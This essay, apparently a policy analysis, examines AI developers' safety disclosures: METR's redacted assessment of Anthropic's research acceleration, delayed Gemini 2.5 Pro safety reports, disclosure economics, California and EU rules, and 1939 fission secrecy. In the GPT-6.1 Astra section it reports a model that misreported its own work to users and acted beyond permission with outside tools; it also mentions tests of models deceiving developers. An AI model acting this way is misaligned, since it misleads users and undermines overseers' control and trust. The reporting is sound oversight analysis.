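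*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Including the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

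Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, which worked from records and interviews. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

### About twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

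The main public evidence is a score called the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In its main analysis, METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period. In the invented example, a true starting rate of 13.5 points a year would cut the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company tunes its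 models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The simplest reading is that Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

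### What METR could not print

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from the assessment. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that text, and it reported that they did.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same ability from less computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The assessment also gives no separate figures for the individual stages of training. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, but that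 the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

The bottlenecks show how much can depend on a redacted detail. Suppose that K's developer uses K to help build its successor. A typical project takes ten weeks, of which researchers work for five and wait for training runs for the other five. If K makes the researchers 12 times faster, their work takes less than half a week, but the project still takes almost five and a half weeks, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.8. Even if K did the researchers' work instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. If training runs took up only one week of the ten, the same 12-fold help would make the project 5.7 times faster, and doing the researchers' work instantly would make it ten times faster.

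An outsider who knows only that research has doubled in speed can't tell whether it is near its limit or has only begun to accelerate. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR also published its overall judgement on bottlenecks, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises as finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to accept that judgement without seeing the details behind it.

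Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that Anthropic had let it publish only part of its evidence, and that the redacted evidence made the case stronger. He may be right that METR saw more persuasive evidence than it published. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same records and settled on 1.5 or 2.5.

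Anthropic also limited what the assessment covered. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this publicly, but because it had reached no conclusion, there is no redacted finding that anyone could later ask to see.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

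Anthropic had published its own account of its research speed in a 186-page risk report on 14 August, two days after METR's work began. The report still rated the danger from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

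METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in that version, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, then admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

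The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, since Anthropic's central estimate was below two and it suspected that the true figure was lower still. But "not yet" suggests that the company was still some way short of two, when it privately thought it might already have reached it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also trivial compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own publication, said it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed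 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The need to keep secrets from rivals doesn't easily explain this omission. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that the company's figure was about two instead of somewhat less than two. Anthropic also let METR's comparison with the private report become public in November, so it evidently did not regard these figures as dangerous by then. It may have wanted a short, definite sentence, but the omission made the company look further from its own threshold than it privately thought it was.

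### How the terms of review changed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's redactions a year earlier on quite different terms. In October 2025 the company gave it a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in full and redacted versions, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged them by four criteria:

1. **Scope:** how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind.
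2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. **Balance:** whether the cuts weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

The small redactions covered details of how Anthropic trained its models, how it filtered training data, how its models differed and where its internal research stood. Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons, and METR agreed that these reasons fitted the redacted details. METR considered only one group of redactions material, which covered estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Claude Opus 4, and details of how that model differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought those redactions were appropriate too, but recommended that Anthropic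 summarise the missing information. The final report acknowledged that Anthropic had shared this information with METR.

A reader of the 2025 report could therefore see where text was missing, and learn from METR, an outsider that had read the missing text, that the reasons for removing it were sound. METR also vouched that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so the reader could trust that the rest was complete. METR (2026) used the same criteria in March for a report on the model Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* in May, however, Anthropic did not ask for an opinion on the redactions, and METR did not judge what the company had left out.

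The May review did also improve on the pilot in that METR published both its original review and the version it wrote after Anthropic had promised corrections. In 2025, readers got only the final text, which raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, with a footnote giving the totals from an earlier draft, six significant and 17 minor.

Anthropic had much more control over the review published on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. METR had agreed to this work before Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and expected later engagements to have different terms.

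A veto can mislead readers even when the company doesn't use it on the review they are reading. Suppose K's developer commissions four reviews and blocks the most critical one. The public then reads three reviews, each with a true statement that the developer removed nothing, and can't tell from those statements that a fourth was blocked.

The assessment of 5 November had the opposite weakness. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and readers know that the evidence is incomplete. The assessment falls between a summary and a detailed report on Charnock and colleagues' scale of public disclosure. METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered, which addresses the fourth of its 2025 criteria. But it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, so readers did not get an outside opinion on their justification and balance, as they did for the much smaller redactions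 of 2025.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. They want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They also want evaluators to state whether any redaction is material. METR had this last protection, but Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

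With this kind of attested redaction, readers must trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so the evaluator's independence matters. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It deserves credit for these disclosures, but the conflict over access is hard to remove while developers choose who gets it.

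### The letters between Liam Byrne and Anthropic

Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade. On 27 November he wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland. Byrne asked for either the complete assessment or an explanation of each redaction by 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

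White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but would not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. The only reason White gave for the redactions was that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

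Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, had taken the same position in November. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Byrne (2026) answered White the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not stop Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition with one another ahead of public safety.

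So far Byrne has only made requests. Commons committees can order people in Britain to produce documents, but the House has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666 and would struggle to obtain records held in San Francisco. A committee's main way to apply pressure is publicity, and Byrne's committee has at least put Anthropic's admission on the record by publishing the letters.

American legislators have also found that a company can choose which parts of a letter to answer. In a follow-up letter about security incidents in Anthropic's tests, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test systems before 23 July. They had asked this on 10 August, but the company's first reply did not address it. Congress can issue a subpoena, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed using one to find out what Anthropic knows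 about its acceleration. Mowshowitz supports the idea.

### Would the details help rivals?

If faster AI research is dangerous, a description of how to speed it up is hazardous information. A less careful developer could use it to build stronger models before its safeguards were ready, and Anthropic might feel pressure to move faster to stay ahead. This concern is consistent with the company's public requests. White's letter cites Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and his later proposal for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

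The same details are also worth a great deal of money, because a rival that knew which training methods had worked could skip the failed experiments and catch up sooner. Byrne was therefore right that Anthropic's explanation fits a company protecting its lead, but it fits equally well with a company worried about a race. The letter's wording doesn't show which motive was stronger.

The harm from disclosure depends partly on the kind of evidence. A rival could copy a training method, but might learn from an estimate of overall algorithmic progress only what is possible. Anthropic had already allowed METR to publish what may be the most encouraging finding for a competitor, that research was running at about twice its old speed, probably mostly because of AI. A second broad average seems unlikely to do much more harm. A figure for one stage of training could do more, because rivals might use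 it to decide where to spend their money. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the cuts were of each type without the redacted text.

Byrne's second request, for confidential disclosure to a committee, is a better test of Anthropic's stated reasons. Both are much weaker here, because a rival would learn nothing unless someone leaked the document. The risk of a leak is real, since METR left some sensitive data exposed in May, but Anthropic accepted a similar risk when it let METR's staff read the evidence. If the company doubts that MPs could keep the report safe or interpret it, it could let Britain's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the full text and advise the committee. If Anthropic refused every confidential arrangement, that would suggest it had a reason it had not given.

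Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if there would otherwise have been no report. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and if legislators press for more disclosure, another developer might conclude from the dispute that it is safer to admit nobody. This risk is a reason to agree the terms before an assessment begins, including who may read the full version.

Anthropic could also promise to publish the redacted evidence after, say, 18 months, unless METR agreed that a passage was still dangerous. Research methods go out of date much faster than a recipe for a virus. METR could publish a hash commitment to the full text now, as Anthropic did for its reports on software flaws.

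The speed limit that Amodei wants would require someone outside the company to measure how fast its research was moving while it was still possible to slow it down, so delayed publication would not be enough. A regulator would probably need the same measures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

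## Late and missing safety reports, and what silence can hide

Readers of METR's assessment at least knew that Anthropic had removed evidence that mattered. When a developer releases a model without a safety report, readers don't know whether it found something alarming, hasn't finished its tests or hasn't written them up. For several weeks in the spring of 2025, Google had a model out with no safety report.

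### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said this was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model launched fully, according to TIME.

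The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported how often the model broke the company's content rules compared with an older Gemini, and how polite its refusals were. The main safety limitations it listed were refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". Google said it had tested for dangerous abilities, but gave no results and promised a separate report "soon".

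Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users. The card was consistent with both, but the first is much more serious because it would mean Google released a model before anyone knew how dangerous it was, while the second would only mean it published the results late. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also reported Google's response that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

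Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers weapons, hacking, automated AI research and the model's ability to deceive its developers. Google compares each result with an alert threshold, which it sets well below the "critical capability level" at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. In one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 75 of 76 easy problems, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

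For about five weeks, the public did not know about a result that calls for action under Google's own policy. The card's summary doesn't date the tests, so it's unclear whether Google knew about the alert when it released the model. Google also wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, so it may have relied partly on those older results at launch.

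The fuller card still had gaps. Google used both its own staff and outside testers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but reported only the internal tests. Its staff had not run open-ended tests on chemical risks. The outside testers had, but the card did not name them or give their results. Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in the summer and again concluded that the model had reached no critical level.

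On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories had promised to be open about their safety testing and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the parliamentarians signed, asked DeepMind's chief executive to:

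1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a timetable for future safety reports;
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted that the AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to launch.

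The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so it is debatable whether Google broke its promise. They also let a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Neither exception explains the delay, because Google eventually published the results. If the hacking scores were safe to publish on 28 April, they were probably safe on 25 March. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than existing models, and Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly one of them.

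Anyone who assumed the worst in April was wrong, at least by Google's own figures, because the delay concealed a warning about hacking but no catastrophic result.

Other developers were late too, or published nothing. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its safety report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which OpenAI's tests had placed below its danger thresholds. Without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

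### Unpublished papers and an unreleased model

Outsiders also learn about models' weaknesses from research papers, and DeepMind reportedly made these harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its vetting of papers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, now.

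Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others or exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety could justify some delay for a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses, since attackers might use the details before OpenAI had fixed them. It's much harder to see how a disappointing score for Gemini could help an attacker. The account rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't compare the papers DeepMind blocked with those it published.

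OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had much worse test results, and the public learned about them from a newspaper. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's planned October release. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

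Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI deserves some credit because it cancelled a valuable product and one of its senior staff explained the reasons on the record. But an interview doesn't replace a system card, and readers can't judge from Jain's description how often the model deceived people or how close it came to meeting the bar.

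Developers normally publish system cards only for models they release, so the cards leave out the models that did worst in testing. Anyone who used the cards to estimate how often new models are deceptive would get too low a figure. An unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company if staff keep using it.

### Anthropic's account of its missing filters

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best counterexample, because the company revealed an embarrassing failure that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Its biological filters were off for outside vendors' raters for the eleven months to April 2026, and the raters had about 133 million exchanges with its models in that time.

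Anthropic disclosed many unflattering details, including that the vendors had vetted the raters and that many vendors had no screening that could stop even a fairly unskilled would-be attacker. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic also withdrew part of its previous risk report, according to The Next Web. In February it had rated the risk from its models as very low, but it had not considered the raters' platforms. It now rates the February risk as low rather than very low.

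It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5, used to search for misuse, flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found nothing worse than a handful of conversations about subjects with both harmless and harmful uses.

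The search can't completely rule out misuse, because it depends on one Claude model's ability to recognise dangerous biology in another's conversations. But readers can see how Anthropic reached its conclusion and where that conclusion is weak, which they could not do with Google's first card.

Anthropic published all this about four months after it closed the gap. It had a good reason to keep quiet while the filters were off, since attackers could have learned from an announcement where to apply for work to exploit the gap. That reason no longer applied once the filters were on. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable. The rivals may have had no such failures, not looked for them, or not disclosed them. Anthropic was less open about a different incident,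 which it removed entirely from the same report.

### Why readers can't simply assume the worst

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it or say nothing. They showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, nearly every seller will disclose.

To see why, suppose that each developer has one safety result between 0, the most alarming, and 1, the most reassuring, with every value equally likely. If all of them kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so any developer with a result above 0.5 would gain by publishing it. The remaining results would average only 0.25, and once readers worked this out, developers above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can take silence as a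 sign of a bad result.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how this reasoning can fail. In his model, investors don't know whether a company's managers have any news to report. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news.

A real need for secrecy has the same effect. Suppose a share *p* of developers must withhold their results for safety reasons, however good or bad the results are, and readers can't tell which developers these are. The rest publish results above some cutoff *t* and withhold those below it.

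Readers treat every silent developer as if it had the average result of the silent group. That group contains a share *p* who had no choice, with an average result of 1/2, and a share (1 − *p*)*t* who chose silence, with an average of *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* has to equal the group's average:

*t* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

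Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2 = *p*/2

If a fifth of developers must withhold their results, *t* is about 0.31. Of 100 developers, 20 must withhold, and their results average 0.5. About 25 of the other 80 choose to stay silent because their results are below 0.31, and those results average about 0.15. The average across all 45 silent developers is 0.31, which equals *t*, as it should.

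The table shows what happens as the need for secrecy becomes more common.

| Share that must withhold (*p*) | Cutoff (*t*) | Silent for safety, per 100 | Silent by choice, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 |

A few developers with a real need for secrecy can make it possible for many others to hide bad results. When only one developer in 100 has such a need, nine others stay silent without one. When half of them do, most of the silent developers have a real need for secrecy, but a developer with a very bad result of 0.05 benefits more from silence than in the first case, because readers treat its result as 0.41.

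### How AI developers differ from the model

The calculation assumes that the need for secrecy does not depend on the result. For AI models the two are closely connected, because a developer that finds no dangerous ability has little to hide. Suppose that only results in the worse half ever need secrecy, and that developers must withhold 40 per cent of those. A fifth of all results must still be withheld, but the cutoff falls from 0.31 to about 0.19, and only about 12 developers in 100 choose silence. Developers are therefore less able to use public safety as a cover for bad results if readers understand that this reason for secrecy mostly applies to bad results.

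Some parts of a finding also need more secrecy than others. Many developers could have good reason to withhold the prompts that drew the virus plan out of model K, so readers can infer little when a report omits them. Very few developers need to hide whether they tested for biological risks at all, or the general level of risk they found, so omitting those is much more suspicious.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers disclose truthfully and completely, but a developer can publish only its good results. It can also choose an easier version of a test, as happened with the virology questions in OpenAI's o3 report. In the simplest versions of these models, publishing costs nothing, whereas a detailed report takes staff time and may help rivals. Developers therefore have another innocent reason to stay silent, which makes bad results easier to hide.

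The argument depends on an audience that notices silence and punishes it. Most of the people who could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free probably never looked for its model card. Researchers, journalists and some members of parliament noticed that it was missing, but Google doesn't depend on them for its sales. If customers don't react to a missing report, a developer has little reason to hurry, even when its results are good.

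The models also depend on everyone agreeing about which results are good. A high hacking score may impress a customer but alarm a regulator. A developer may therefore want to publish a frightening result, as Anthropic's critics suspected with Claude Mythos, while keeping quiet about a duller failure such as a missing filter.

### What California and the European Union require

A law can make silence less ambiguous by requiring every developer to publish the same kind of report at the same time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are both attempts at this. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among those that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined,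 so it has to show compliance another way.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| When | The model report is due by the time of deployment | No fixed date for the public summary |
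| What they may remove | Material whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The Code does not require a public explanation of each removal |
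| Who holds the full version | The developer, for five years | The developer and the European AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's stricter tier covers developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a new model's report by the time they deploy it, so a company in Google's position could not wait 34 days. It might dispute what counts as deployment, because the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A small trial could qualify, but it would be very hard to argue that Google was mainly evaluating Gemini 2.5 Pro when it gave the model to hundreds of millions of people.

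The law's rule on redactions also helps readers. If K's developer cuts the passage on elicitation from its report, it has to disclose, for example, that it removed a description of testing methods in order to protect public safety. Readers then know that something is missing and can ask whether the reason is plausible. But the developer can keep this explanation vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret. SB 53 also doesn't require an outsider to read the missing text and vouch for the reason, as METR did for Anthropic in 2025.

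European officials are better placed than Californian ones to catch a misleading report, because the AI Office receives much more detail than the public does. The Code also addresses a weakness of the Gemini launch by expecting developers to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The European public may see less than Californians do, because developers can omit material from a summary without marking where.

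Neither set of rules would clearly have forced the disclosures about GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's filters. OpenAI never deployed Astra, so SB 53 required no public report on it. The law does require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the public doesn't receive it. As for the filters, Kodama and Chen list four kinds of incident that developers must report to California within 15 days:

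- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls.

A filter that is off for eleven months without known harm does not seem to fit any of them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's February rating of "very low" turned out to be too favourable, but the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

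A developer with a bad result can still claim a ground for redaction that doesn't apply, so the size of the fines matters. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn how strictly it will apply them. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

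### What reviewers have found

Independent reviews give mixed results on how open developers are, but the main ones did not test whether any company had broken the law. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. These grades also reflect matters such as lobbying and support for voluntary agreements, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of safety reports.

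The experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities, with no data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model approached a dangerous level.

In June, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model and test measure, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders had supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually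 had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of the cases.

Most of these were ordinary benchmarks, and safety can hardly explain why a developer would omit the settings for a mathematics test. Developers evidently often report poorly even when they have nothing dangerous to hide. A gap in a biological evaluation is therefore weaker evidence of concealment, since the developer may report all its tests badly.

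SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and fines them if they don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them, and what would count as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". Because a developer can be fined for missing a 30-day reporting deadline it set itself, but can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate", the law may discourage the precise commitments that would let outsiders notice when a report is missing.

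## The physicists who withheld fission results in 1939 and 1940

In the cases so far, one company decided what to withhold, and it could do little if a rival found and published the same thing. In 1939 a few physicists tried to solve that problem by asking competing laboratories in several countries to all withhold their findings on nuclear fission, with no law or contract to enforce the request. Their first attempt failed within about ten weeks, but a second in 1940 kept important results out of print until after the Second World War.

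### What they wanted to hide

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases new neutrons, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction.

A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more, so the exact number of neutrons each fission releases mattered a great deal. If it releases two, at least half of them must split another nucleus, compared with fewer than a third if it releases three and a half. The uranium and its surroundings can absorb the rest.

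Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. While living in Britain, he had patented the idea and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) discusses the same patent, as part of a study by MIRI, an AI safety institute, of early efforts to avert predicted problems.

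### The appeal of 1939

In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it might kill them. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and preparing for it.

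On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promised to cable if physicists in America agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came, the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March it reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

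The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished their papers on 15 March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them the next day to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

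When news of the Paris paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to agree to withhold his results, because the Columbia group could read his work while keeping its own secret. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

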